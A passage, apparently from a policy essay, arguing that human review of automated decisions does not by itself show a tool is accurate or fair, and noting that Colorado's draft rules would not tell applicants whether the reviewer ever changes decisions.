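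This reply justifies requiring human review for some purposes, but it does not justify using a bad tool. If the reviewer's job is to hear people and give reasons, the organisation needs other evidence that the tool is accurate and fair. If her job is to catch errors, none of the rules described here explicitly requires the organisation to measure how many she catches. Colorado's draft rules would give a rejected applicant an answer within 45 days from a trained person with the power to change the decision, but the applicant would not necessarily learn whether that person had ever changed one.
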